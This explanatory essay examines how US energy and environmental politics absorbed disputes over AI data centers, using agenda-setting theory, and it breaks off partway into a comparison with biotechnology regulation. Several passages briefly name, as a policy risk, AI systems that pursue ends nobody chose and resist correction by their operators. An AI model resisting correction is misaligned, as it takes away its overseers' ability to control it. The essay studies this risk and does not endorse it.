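# How Energy and Environmental Politics Took In the Debate over AI

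## What was already being fought over when AI data centers arrived?

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, which are buildings full of servers, storage and network equipment that need a great deal of electricity, some land and often a lot of water. As technology companies built more and larger data centers to train and run AI models, many American counties and state legislatures first had to deal with AI as a question about a building. They had dealt with buildings that used a lot of electricity before. People had fought for decades over electric bills, power plants, transmission lines, dirty air and lost farmland, and the groups on each side already had members, lawyers and firm opinions.

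### What a data center uses

Data centers predate the AI boom and also handle streaming video, card payments and stored files, so people who object to a data center are not always objecting to AI. Early data centers were often rooms inside office buildings. Since the early 2000s, organizations have moved their computing into large off-site facilities, as Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) explain in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*. The largest are called "hyperscale", which usually means at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some people use the word for any data center owned by a company like Amazon or Google. Hyperscale sites held about 20% of data center capacity in 2018 and 48% in 2025.

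AI has raised the amount of power that one data center needs. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while an AI hyperscale site can draw more than 100 MW, enough to use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. According to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026), a guide for Congress, roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computing equipment and about 40% runs the cooling.

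The best national figures come from a federal laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that data centers used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and projects 11.8% for 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 9.5% to 15.3%, depending on how many AI chips companies install, how long the chips last and how heavily companies use them. The model starts from expected equipment shipments and leaves out shortages of grid power, so its projection may be too high. Lawson and colleagues cite a bank's May 2026 forecast that only 50 to 60% of the capacity due in the next year or two would open on time. Data centers are also spread unevenly across the country, and in 2024 Virginia was the only state where they used more than a fifth of the electricity.

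Water use is harder to assess. Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water, which saves electricity. Chillers that use no water draw more power, so a company that responds to complaints about water can worsen complaints about power. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) gives an estimate of 17 billion gallons for data centers' direct water use in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014. According to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, the power plants that supply data centers consume far more, about 211 billion gallons, but direct use and power generation together make up less than 1% of the country's water consumption.

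The effect on a town's water system depends on the individual site, and sites vary widely. Cooley and Shimabuku compiled figures for 65 facilities from company reports and a research paper. Withdrawals ranged from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day, with a median of 121,000, compared with an average of 18,000 for a large office building and 3,000 for a large warehouse. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an earlier report by the state's legislative auditor, JLARC, found that most data centers in the state use no more water than a large office building. Both findings may be right, since Cooley and Shimabuku's sample leans toward large Google and Microsoft sites, their office figure dates from 2012, and JLARC studied a state with many smaller and older data centers.

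Few people work in a data center once it opens. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, while some distribution warehouses have one for every 650. The same site may employ 1,500 people at the height of construction, but a single building takes only 12 to 18 months to put up. Latitude Media's *Data center jobs aren't at servers they're in energy* reports that 25 to 40 operators can run 100 MW at the most automated campuses. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, a toolkit for opponents, cites a report by the utility Indiana Michigan Power that data centers create about a hundredth as many jobs per unit of electricity as factories and other industrial customers do.

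Opponents argue that data centers employ too few people to be a good deal for the places that host them. County officials in Virginia told JLARC that the small workforce can be an advantage, because a business with few workers adds little traffic and few schoolchildren but still pays property tax on its computers. In Loudoun County, outside Washington, data centers supplied 31% of local revenue in the 2023 fiscal year.

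### Who decides

A data center developer needs permission to build, an electricity supply, usually a water connection, and permits for wastewater and air emissions. Different bodies control these, and each may act only on certain kinds of complaint.

| Body | What it controls | What it may hear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning board, with the elected county or town council above it | Siting: whether and where a developer may build | The building will be too loud, or too close to homes and farms. |
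| State utility commission | Electricity rates and utility investment | Households will pay for plants and lines that only the data center needs. |
| State environmental agency | Permits for air pollution, water withdrawals and discharges | Generators will foul the air, or the site will strain a river or aquifer. |
| State legislature | Taxes, and the powers of state and local bodies | Almost any objection, including one to AI itself. |
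| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Interstate transmission and wholesale power markets | Big new customers will strain the regional grid or shift its costs onto others. |

A zoning board has no power to act on a resident's complaint that AI will put people out of work. Even when a local body can act on a complaint, its rules may not suit the problem. Data centers give off a constant low hum, but JLARC found that Virginia's noise ordinances mostly target parties and barking dogs and carry a maximum civil penalty of $500. Some counties did not know whether they could set a noise limit in their zoning code instead.

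The developer's choice of power supply also affects which regulators review the project. Most developers buy from the local utility, which brings in the utility commission. Others plan their own generators on or beside the site, usually gas-fired, which makes the air permit more important. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines for its AI supercomputer, and residents of an area with high cancer risk fought the project over air pollution. The civil rights group NAACP sued, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recounts.

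Federal authority over all this is limited. Texas runs most of its own grid outside FERC's reach, and elsewhere the states keep most of the control over power plants and retail rates. The energy secretary had asked for a federal rule on connecting large customers to the grid, but in June 2026 FERC declined to claim jurisdiction, as Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster* reported. Instead, it told the regional grid operators it oversees to justify their own rules or revise them.

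### The older sides

The fight over rates goes back to the early 1900s, when states gave each electric utility a monopoly over a territory. In return, the utility had to serve everyone there and get a regulator's approval for its prices. Consumer advocates have argued ever since on behalf of ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay regulated bills, while utilities have argued for enough revenue to cover their costs and give investors a return. Bills were already rising before most people had heard of hyperscale data centers. Lawson and colleagues cite research that attributes the increases from 2019 to 2025 mainly to spending on aging grids, and partly to gas prices, storms and state environmental policy.

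Environmental groups came to the same hearings to oppose coal and gas plants for their pollution and their effect on the climate, usually against utilities and fuel suppliers. The two kinds of advocate are natural allies against an expensive gas plant, but they can disagree when the cleaner replacement also costs money. Landowners joined in wherever a transmission line was to cross working farmland. Building trades unions have tended to support almost any construction because their members do the work, and they have benefited greatly from data centers. A union representative in Northern Virginia told JLARC that demand from the industry had helped raise the number of apprentices in each training course from 300 to 500. Developers want land, quick permits and tax relief. Virginia already had a sales tax exemption, which saved data center companies and their tenants $928 million in the 2023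 fiscal year.

For years, the total amount of electricity was not the main dispute. Virginia's demand was essentially flat from 2006 to 2020 because efficiency gains offset population growth. JLARC forecasts that demand will double within ten years if data center growth is unconstrained. Meeting even half of the unconstrained demand, without regard to the state's clean energy law, would require a large new gas plant about every two years for 15 years. Growth on that scale reopens nearly all the old disputes at once, including which fuels to burn and whose land transmission lines cross.

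Some opponents of data centers also campaigned against fracking, the high-pressure drilling method for natural gas that New York banned in 2014. One is Alex Beauchamp of the environmental group Food and Water Watch, which by 2026 was pressing New York for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on large data centers. Beauchamp told Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, that the new campaign felt like the early days of the fracking fight, when many Republicans also opposed drilling. Fracking later became a partisan issue, and only five states now ban it.

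### The AI questions that could have come first

Energy is one of several worries about AI, and ten years ago few people would have guessed that it would fill so many public hearings. People also worry about losing jobs to AI, about the personal data that companies feed into their systems, and about what chatbots do to young users. Other concerns are the misuse of AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems that pursue ends nobody chose and resist correction. There is also concern that a few companies or governments will gain too much power from the technology.

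Most of these have little to do with where a building stands. Jobs seem to be an exception, but a county board weighs the 50 permanent jobs at the site and has no say over the office work that the machines inside may replace. People raise the wider worries at hearings anyway. Brookings reports that some opponents talk about AI taking jobs and the power of large technology companies, and Teirstein and Yoder mention existential fears about AI alongside light pollution among the reasons people turn up.

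Absorption here means that existing groups and agencies treat a new issue as a case of their old one and apply existing laws to it. Teirstein and Yoder mean something different when they suggest that the backlash may be "waiting to be absorbed" by party politics, although one kind of absorption can follow the other. An anti-gas campaigner who opposes a data center because of its turbines has absorbed AI into the politics of energy, perhaps without holding any view about AI. Groups that do this bring money, experience and access to bodies that can block projects, but also their own priorities. Which worries about AI gain attention as a result, and which are neglected?

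### Timeline, December 2024 to December 2026

Most of these dates come from Lawson and colleagues.

- **December 9, 2024:** JLARC publishes its study of data centers in Virginia, home of the world's largest data center market.
- **December 20, 2024:** The Department of Energy announces a Berkeley Lab report that expects data center demand to double or triple by 2028.
- **July 23, 2025:** President Trump signs an order to speed up federal permits for data centers.
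- **October 23, 2025:** Energy Secretary Chris Wright directs FERC to consider rules for connecting large customers to the grid.
- **December 18, 2025:** FERC tells PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., to change its rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.
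- **March 4, 2026:** Trump announces the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise by technology companies to pay the full cost of their power, with no means of enforcement.
- **June 2026:** Voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently ban data centers.
- **June 18, 2026:** FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large customers.
- **July 1, 2026:** Virginia begins to tax the electricity that data centers use, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to George Mason University (2026).
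- **July 14, 2026:** New York becomes the first state to impose a moratorium, pausing state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year.
- **August 3, 2026:** Governor Greg Abbott of Texas orders a pause on data center development until the state has audited the projects waiting to connect to its grid.
- **December 31, 2026:** Deadline that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, has set itself for sending FERC proposed requirements for large customers.

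## How do existing groups take over a new issue?

Political scientists and sociologists have studied for decades why governments act on some problems and ignore others that look just as serious. Hardly any of this research concerns AI, and no single theory covers a new issue's whole path from complaint to law, but together the theories suggest a plausible sequence. A problem has to win some attention, and someone has to explain who caused it. An organization then has to decide to take up the problem and bring it to an institution that can act. Other groups, and eventually the political parties, choose sides. Real issues often skip a step or take the steps in a different order.

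### Limited room

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource. In their model, every arena where people discuss problems, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a "carrying capacity" that limits how many problems it can handle at once, so problems compete for places. A problem that gets into one arena has a better chance of getting into others, but it needs fresh drama to stay. According to a summary quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*, a few problems get a great deal of attention, a larger number stay alive because professionals and activists keep working on them, and most remain at the margins.

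The model predicts that a risk will keep the public's attention if it keeps producing events. Global warming drew little attention from the American public until the heat and drought of the summer of 1988, although scientists had been describing it for years. Data centers produce events constantly because each project has its own announcement, hearing and vote.

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, had already given a harsher account of the competition. More intense conflicts push aside less intense ones, so that "every great conflict overwhelms a multitude of lesser ones." On this view, the biggest danger to a cause is a larger, unrelated fight that takes away its audience. A fight over electric bills could then push other worries about AI off the agenda (the short list of problems that officials or the public are paying attention to), even among people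 who have both kinds of worry. Researchers have begun to test in experiments whether one worry about AI displaces another.

Schattschneider also argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on its scope, meaning who takes part. If Harry steps into a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the quarrel changes no matter what Harry does. People who are losing a private dispute therefore have a reason to bring in the public, while those who are winning have a reason to keep it private. For example, a family that cannot persuade its neighbor not to sell to a developer will go to the county board. If this is right, a risk survives when the people on the losing side can find others to join them. Schattschneider gave no data for these claims, and opened the article, a presidential address to the American Political Science Association, by conceding that a point of view cannot be proved.

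### Someone to blame

Misfortunes are not automatically political. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989), Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a public problem when someone tells a convincing story that moves its cause from fate to human action. Stone sorted the stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone meant the result:

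- **Accidental:** nobody chose the act or the harm, as with a flood.
- **Intentional:** someone knowingly caused the harm. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of companies that put profits ahead of pollution control.
- **Inadvertent:** someone acted on purpose but did not intend the harm, as when a utility builds a power line for one customer and everyone's bill goes up.
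- **Mechanical:** the harm comes through a machine, or through people who behave like one, carrying out somebody else's design.

People suspected of causing a harm usually say it was an accident, while their critics say it was intentional or at least careless. An AI system that resists its operators is hard to fit into Stone's categories. Its resistance would not be mechanical, because nobody designed it to resist. Critics are likely to call the developer reckless, which is a version of the inadvertent story, and developers can reply that nobody could have foreseen it.

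Stone's theory predicts that a risk will do well politically if people can trace it to one party who could have acted differently. Explanations with many interacting causes do badly because they leave nobody responsible and nothing obvious to fix. In the research that Lawson and colleagues cite, for example, aging grids are the main cause of recent increases in electric bills, but a speaker at a hearing cannot do much with that explanation. "The data center will raise your bill" is a much better political story, and it may well be right about future bills even where it is wrong about past ones.

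There is some indirect evidence that blame spreads easily. Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025) studied American political debate and found that claims about who caused what became more common after the 2016 presidential election. Politicians in government mostly claimed credit, while those in opposition cast blame, and the blame spread more virally than the credit. This fits Stone's theory, but it does not show that a problem with a culprit attracts more attention than a problem without one.

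### An organization that adopts it

Most people who attend a hearing come because a group they trust told them the subject concerns them. Sociologists study this using the idea of a frame, a way of describing an issue that picks out a cause, victims and a remedy. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) uses observations of religious movements, the peace movement and neighborhood groups to describe four ways an organization aligns its frame with a person's views.

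In frame bridging, an organization connects two sets of concerns that already fit together. A consumer group that has long fought rate increases can write to its members about data centers and change little else in the letter. In frame amplification, the organization stresses something people already value, such as a family farm. In frame extension, it widens its program to attract new people, as when an environmental group starts talking about AI and jobs because its new audience worries about them. Frame transformation is the most demanding because people have to replace an old understanding with a new one. Someone who came to complain about noise might leave convinced that companies should not build more powerful AI.

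Snow and colleagues (1986) hold that some kind of alignment is necessary before anyone takes part in a movement. Bridging requires the least change from members and transformation the most, so the theory suggests that groups will most easily take up the risks closest to their existing work. The evidence for the theory was thin for a long time, and Benford (1997), who co-wrote the 1986 article, said the time was ripe for systematic empirical studies. A more basic difficulty is that a study of movements that formed cannot show how many possible links nobody made.

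In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examined why campaigners since the early 1990s had won bans on some weapons but ignored at least as many comparable ones. Landmines and blinding lasers had campaigns, while depleted uranium and autonomous weapons had no serious one at the time. Carpenter argues that a few highly connected organizations decide which causes the rest of the network will take seriously, and smaller activists have to persuade those organizations first.

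Autonomous weapons soon became a good test of the argument in a case about AI. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, activists had been raising the subject since 2004, but other advocacy groups had almost entirely ignored them. Then in 2012 Human Rights Watch, one of the best-known human rights organizations, took it up. By April 2013 a group of organizations was outside Parliament in London, launching a campaign for a ban. The activists had had their argument for eight years but had lacked an established organization to make it with them.

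Leading organizations look for causes with an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clear problem with a credible solution, and emotional appeal, according to E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes*. The cause should also differ from the organization's existing ones, but not too much. Opponents of infant male circumcision had trouble meeting these criteria. The perpetrators in their story were parents, the harm lacked the medical proof that Amnesty International wanted, and the World Health Organization was promoting circumcision as a protection against HIV. Their campaign also competed with the one against female genital mutilation, which most advocates thought much graver. The review criticizes the book for saying little about the special interests that may influence these organizations.

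Having blameless victims does not guarantee that advocates will take up an issue. Carpenter's earlier *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007) examined the stigma against children born of wartime rape, which had received little advocacy. Focus groups with humanitarian workers suggested that relations across different networks of organizations, more than anything inside one network, decide which issues get taken up. In focus groups for the later *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), practitioners named five kinds of influence, but when they judged particular candidate issues they kept returning to two, the character of the issue and the relations among organizations.

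Carpenter's work therefore predicts that a risk survives as an issue if it suits a central organization and does not embarrass that organization's allies. This research is the most direct available on why causes fail, but it relies heavily on what practitioners say about their own choices, and it concerns international campaigns. County politics may have weaker gatekeepers, since a dozen neighbors can fill a zoning hearing without a national organization's support.

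### An institution that can act

A group that takes up a cause then has to find an institution with the authority to decide the issue. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones call such an institution a venue, and they call the common understanding of an issue its policy image. As long as people see a subject as technical and dull, specialists and the affected industry can usually keep it in one friendly venue. Opponents who keep losing there try to change the image so that officials in another institution see the subject as their business too. Baumgartner and Jones's book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) follows several issues over 50 to 80 years, with nuclear power as the main case.

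The change of venue lets in people whom the old arrangement kept out. Baumgartner and Jones called the result "subsystem collapse" in a 1991 passage that Hudson quotes in *Subsystem collapse*, and they added that it happens in degrees. The theory of punctuated equilibrium, set out in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, uses the same mechanism to explain why policy tends to change gradually for years and then abruptly.

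Data centers used to be seen as economic development, and the venues friendly to them were the bodies that grant tax relief and zoning changes. Opponents who describe them as a cause of higher bills or pollution can go instead to the utility commission or the state environmental agency. The prediction is that a risk stays in the debate when at least one other venue is open to it.

Schattschneider makes the converse point that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is "to provide no arena for it", or no public agency with any power over it. He also defends slow and complicated procedures, which critics often call undemocratic, because each delay gives people another occasion to agitate. A project that needs a rezoning, a power contract and an air permit offers several such occasions. But he also lists localism among the ideas that keep conflicts small, so even if a county is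 the easiest place to stop a building, it may be a poor place to start a national argument about AI.

### Firm beliefs or opportunism?

The theories disagree most about the groups themselves. Paul Sabatier's *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) studies areas of policy over a decade or more and identifies the important actors as coalitions of groups and officials who work together for years toward shared policy aims. Beliefs hold a coalition together, and its members rarely give up their basic values or their main positions on the subject. Evidence can change their minds, but mostly about details such as a budget or the wording of a rule. A later chapter on the paper describes its premise as the idea that people enter politics to act on their beliefs, and not simply on their material interests. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) add that the framework grew partly out of a wish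 to take scientific and technical information more seriously.

According to Sabatier, a coalition uses a new issue as further evidence for what it already believes, so the risks that stay in the debate are those that support an existing position. Environmental groups would treat data centers as another reason to stop building gas plants, and consumer advocates would treat them as another cost that utilities want to pass on to customers.

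In David Karol's *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), politicians have more freedom to change position. Karol describes a party as a coalition of groups that its politicians have to manage. A party may change position because a group already in it has changed its mind, as Democrats became more protectionist on trade when labor unions did. It may also change by taking in a new group with strong demands, as Republicans did with opponents of abortion. Or politicians may take up an issue to win votes, without pressure from any organized group. Many officeholders stay on and adopt the new position.

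Karol's work predicts that a risk will survive in party politics if the people who care intensely about it belong to one party and no equally valuable group in that party objects. Data centers fit these conditions poorly in both parties. Environmental groups and building trades unions often work with Democrats, but they want opposite things from a construction project. Republicans have to deal with rural landowners as well as developers and technology companies.

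Sabatier's account is mostly about organized groups and Karol's is mostly about politicians, so they conflict less than they seem to. But they can lead to different predictions about a particular group. Suppose a company offers to pay the full cost of its electricity and to run its data center on new solar power. Consumer advocates and climate groups should drop most of their objections if beliefs about energy drive their opposition, but they should find a new objection if they took up the issue because it brings in members and donations. An honest change of mind would look much like the second case, so what the groups said among themselves before the offer would matter too.

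The theories also disagree about whether one worry helps another. Frame bridging suggests that a worry about AI and jobs can get into a hearing by being linked to a worry about electricity bills. Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that there is limited room for public issues, like Schattschneider's idea that conflicts are unequal, suggests that the worry about electricity bills will crowd out the one about jobs. Both can happen at different stages. The worry about jobs may help draw people to the hearing and still be missing from the law that the legislature passes.

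### Five tests

None of these scholars proposed the five tests below. They are a synthesis of the research, and the synthesis takes some liberties with it. A new risk is more likely to survive absorption if people can answer yes to most of these questions:

- **Culprit:** Can people name a company or official who caused the harm and could stop it? This comes from Stone, and from Carpenter's findings about perpetrators.
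- **Local victims:** Can people point to those who are suffering, or will suffer, and do they live near one another? Carpenter supplies the victims. Their closeness matters because neighbors can easily join the same fight and vote for the same officials.
- **Organization:** Does an established group already have a mission that covers the harm? Snow and colleagues, Carpenter and Sabatier all point this way.
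- **Agency:** Does a public body have legal power over the harm? Baumgartner and Jones and Schattschneider are the main sources.
- **Dated decision:** Must a public body vote or rule by a known date? Schattschneider's occasions for agitation and Hilgartner and Bosk's need for drama both suggest that it helps.

There is no separate test of Karol's argument, because parties tend to affect how far a risk gets more than whether a group picks it up.

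The table applies the tests to four risks in the United States. The ratings are judgments, and others could reasonably disagree with a few of them.

| Risk | Culprit | Local victims | Organization | Agency | Dated decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher household power bills | Yes: the developer and the utility | Yes: the utility's customers | Yes: consumer advocates | Yes: the utility commission | Yes: a ruling on rates |
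| Local water use | Yes: the site's operator | Yes, where supplies are tight | Yes: environmental groups | Partly: powers over water vary by state | Yes: a permit or zoning vote |
| Job losses from automation | Partly: the employer, but causes are mixed | Partly: often scattered | Yes: unions, where workers have one | Mostly no | Rarely: when a union contract expires |
| An AI system acting outside human control | Partly: the developer, once something happens | No: possibly everyone | Partly: specialist groups, mostly new | Partly: limited powers over developers | No: the company picks the release date |

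Power bills pass every test, and they would pass even if data centers had little to do with the increase, because people only need to be able to name a culprit, rightly or wrongly. Water does nearly as well, although a large part of the country has no shortage. Based on these tests, people would probably complain about water even where a data center uses no more of it than an office building.

People worried about job losses have unions on their side, which is a considerable advantage. But most American office workers do not belong to a union, and someone who isn't hired may never learn that software was the reason. American labor law can require a large employer to give notice of mass layoffs, but it generally does not let an agency stop employers from replacing people with machines, so unions have no obvious place to take the complaint.

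Among AI issues, loss of human control does worst. A small number of specialists can keep it alive, as they do for problems in the middle of Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy, but they have few of the advantages that a ratepayer group has at a utility commission. The release of a powerful model has a date and may be very consequential, but no county board votes on it.

None of the five tests measures how much harm a risk would do, so a minor risk could pass them all and a catastrophic one could fail them all.

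### What would count against the tests

The table's good fit is limited evidence for the tests, because anyone writing them in 2026 already knows that power bills became a big issue. In a fair trial, people would rate new risks before the outcomes were known, and researchers would then count the hearings and legislative bills on each one over the next few years. If the ratings did not predict the counts, the tests would be of little use.

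Autonomous weapons count somewhat against the synthesis. In 2012 the campaign had no local victims in any ordinary sense and only a hypothetical culprit, but it took off once Human Rights Watch joined. Perhaps the organization test should carry much more weight than the others. If so, a single large membership group that took up the loss of human control could change that row's prospects, even if nothing else in the row changed. The children in Carpenter's 2007 study pose the opposite problem. They were clear victims, and organizations with a broad human rights mission could have taken up their cause, but hardly any did.

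Comparing counties would help check whether a dated decision matters. Some counties let developers build "by right", so a project that meets existing rules needs no vote by elected officials. Others hold a hearing and a vote. If similar projects met equally strong opposition in both kinds of county, the test would look wrong. Researchers would have to watch for counties that dropped by-right building because opposition had already grown.

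That last problem also applies to the agency and organization tests, because public alarm sometimes leads legislatures to create agencies and activists to found organizations. Where attention came first, the agency or organization is a result of that attention and cannot explain it. The dates should show which came first in each case. If the measured size of a harm predicted attention better than the five tests together, the simplest explanation would be that people mostly worry about the things that hurt them most.

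## What was left out when biotechnology was put under older laws?

Genetic engineering is a fairer case for checking the five tests than data centers are, because people have had fifty years to see which worries about it lasted. The United States never passed a general law on genetic engineering. Officials applied existing laws on environmental review, pesticides, food and crop disease to it, and worries those laws didn't cover were hard to press.

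### A meeting about accidents

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to test whether a common laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish malignant. Microbiologists feared that the altered strain might come into contact with the *E. coli* in people's intestines, and Berg called off the work in early 1972, as Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the hazards.

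The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, it was held to manage the risk that researchers would accidentally create harmful pathogens. The participants proposed tighter containment for more dangerous experiments, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines on that basis.

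The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept two large subjects off the agenda, deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering people. Peterson writes that fear of new biological weapons had been prominent in the 1950s and 1960s but was easing by the early 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union moved toward a ban. One of the four nonscientists at the conference brought many of its leaders back 25 years later, and writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they agreed the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organizers had deliberately narrowed the questions to safety.

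The Asilomar organizers were probably right to limit the agenda, if success means agreement. Biologists could settle in a few days how to ventilate a laboratory, but they could not have settled whether anyone should redesign human beings. The optimism about the weapons ban, however, was a mistake. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then built a huge secret weapons program that used genetic engineering. Guidelines for American laboratories would not have stopped that program, so leaving weapons out at Asilomar may have made little difference.

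### Cambridge, 1976

The research reached local politics when Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for it in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the work from the city. At a hearing recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room did not know their abbreviations. On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the experiments that NIH considered more dangerous, according to *Current Opinion*, from the magazine of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists. The council later extended the moratorium by four months.

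The council also appointed a board of residents, including a doctor and a public health nurse, to study whether the research might harm public health in the city. The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines and some extra local rules. In February 1977 the council adopted those rules unanimously. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Vellucci voted for them.

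Some critics had a broader complaint. The MIT biologist Ethan Signer warned television viewers that the technique could lead to "genetic engineering of people", as the Science History Institute recounts. The Cambridge board could not act on that warning because its subject was public health inside the city limits. The ordinance that followed required institutions to write manuals of laboratory procedure, and it did give residents real oversight of laboratory work in the city. Cambridge Day (2026) calls the ordinance the first of its kind in the country and says the debate led to the city's later biotechnology boom, though having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more.

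Harvard responded to the friction by seeking federal control of the standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s but passed none.

### A lawsuit about frost

Jeremy Rifkin, the activist who led the Foundation on Economic Trends, had moral as well as environmental objections to genetic engineering. In June 1983 he persuaded dozens of religious leaders to call for a ban on heritable changes to human genes, but Congress did not enact one. His foundation's lawsuit over a potato field, filed three months later, got much further.

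The potatoes were part of an experiment by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley. Some common bacteria on leaves make a protein that helps ice crystals form. The scientists wanted to spray crops with bacteria that lacked the gene for this protein, hoping they would crowd out the ordinary bacteria and protect the plants from frost. NIH approved the trial in June 1983. It would have been the first authorized release of a genetically engineered organism into the environment.

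The foundation relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970 and requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. An agency first writes a short environmental assessment, and if it finds that the effects may be significant, it must prepare a much longer environmental impact statement. An agency that has properly studied a harm may still go ahead, so a judge reviews the quality of the study, not the wisdom of the project. For opponents, the law is mainly a way to delay projects and force disclosure.

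NIH had made itself vulnerable to such a suit. Its 1976 guidelines banned all deliberate releases, and the accompanying impact statement warned that escaped organisms might multiply and spread. In 1978 NIH let its director waive the ban but wrote almost nothing about the environmental effects of waivers. The director suggested that clearer standards might follow, but they never did. A congressional subcommittee had meanwhile described releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk" and doubted that NIH's advisers had the expertise to judge them.

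In May 1984, a week before the Berkeley field trial was due to start, a federal judge blocked it and barred NIH from approving any other release. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit agreed that NIH had not given the environment the attention that the law demanded, and kept the trial on hold until the agency completed a proper assessment. The court threw out the ban on approving other releases as too broad, but warned that it would stop any other experiment that NIH reviewed as poorly.

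The suit is a good example of the frame bridging that Snow and colleagues described. Rifkin's co-plaintiffs in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1984) included Environmental Action and David Brower, who had run the Sierra Club. They could join a case about organisms spreading through the countryside without taking a position on the human genome.

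They mostly won a delay, though the case also helped move the decision from a funder of medical research to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which knew more about ecology. The EPA approved nearly the same experiment for a private company, treating the bacteria as a pesticide, and in March 1986 a court upheld the permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The company sprayed a California strawberry patch in April 1987.

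The foundation also used NEPA against the Army over a planned laboratory for testing biological agents at Dugway, Utah. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), a judge ruled that the Army did not yet have to study tests with genetically altered material, because it was only considering them, but found its assessment of the renovation inadequate. The Asilomar organizers had set aside the subject of biological weapons, and it reached court here as a dispute over the environmental assessment of a building.

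### Three agencies and no new law

In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which still guides American policy on biotechnology. A Reagan Library (1986) statement presented it as a safety policy and said that biotechnology would become a major industry and that the United States led the world in it. Three agencies would regulate the new products under laws they already enforced.

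| Agency | Older law | When an engineered organism comes under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture Department (USDA) | Plant pest and quarantine laws of 1957 and 1912, now part of the Plant Protection Act of 2000 | It may be a plant pest. |
| EPA | Pesticide law and, for some microbes, the 1976 law on toxic substances | It acts as a pesticide, or it is a new kind of microbe in commercial use. |
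| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Food and drug law | People or animals will consume it. |

The Framework's central principle was to regulate the product, not the process. Under this principle, officials should treat two plants with the same traits alike, even if one came from a laboratory and the other from ordinary breeding. EPA had favored a process-based approach in 1984 but abandoned it in 1986 (Hoffmann 2013). There is a good scientific argument for the principle, since breeders can produce a toxic plant without genetic engineering.

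Critics objected at once that nobody had written these laws with biotechnology in mind. Fogelman described overlaps between the agencies and gaps where none of them clearly had authority. Representatives of the Ecological Society of America and the American Society for Microbiology warned in July 1986 that some harmful products might not get a full review. No agency was responsible for considering patents on living things, the market power of seed companies or the morality of biotechnology itself. People who cared about those matters had to argue about pests, pesticides and food safety instead.

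### A grass and a mushroom

USDA's rules show how much can depend on a definition. Under the 1987 regulations, the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates an engineered organism if the organism itself, the source of the new DNA or the vehicle that carries the DNA is a plant pest, or if officials have reason to think that the result is one. For years this covered most engineered crops, because developers commonly inserted genes using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumors in plants. A crop could therefore come under review because of the tool used to make it, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that regulators should ignore the process.

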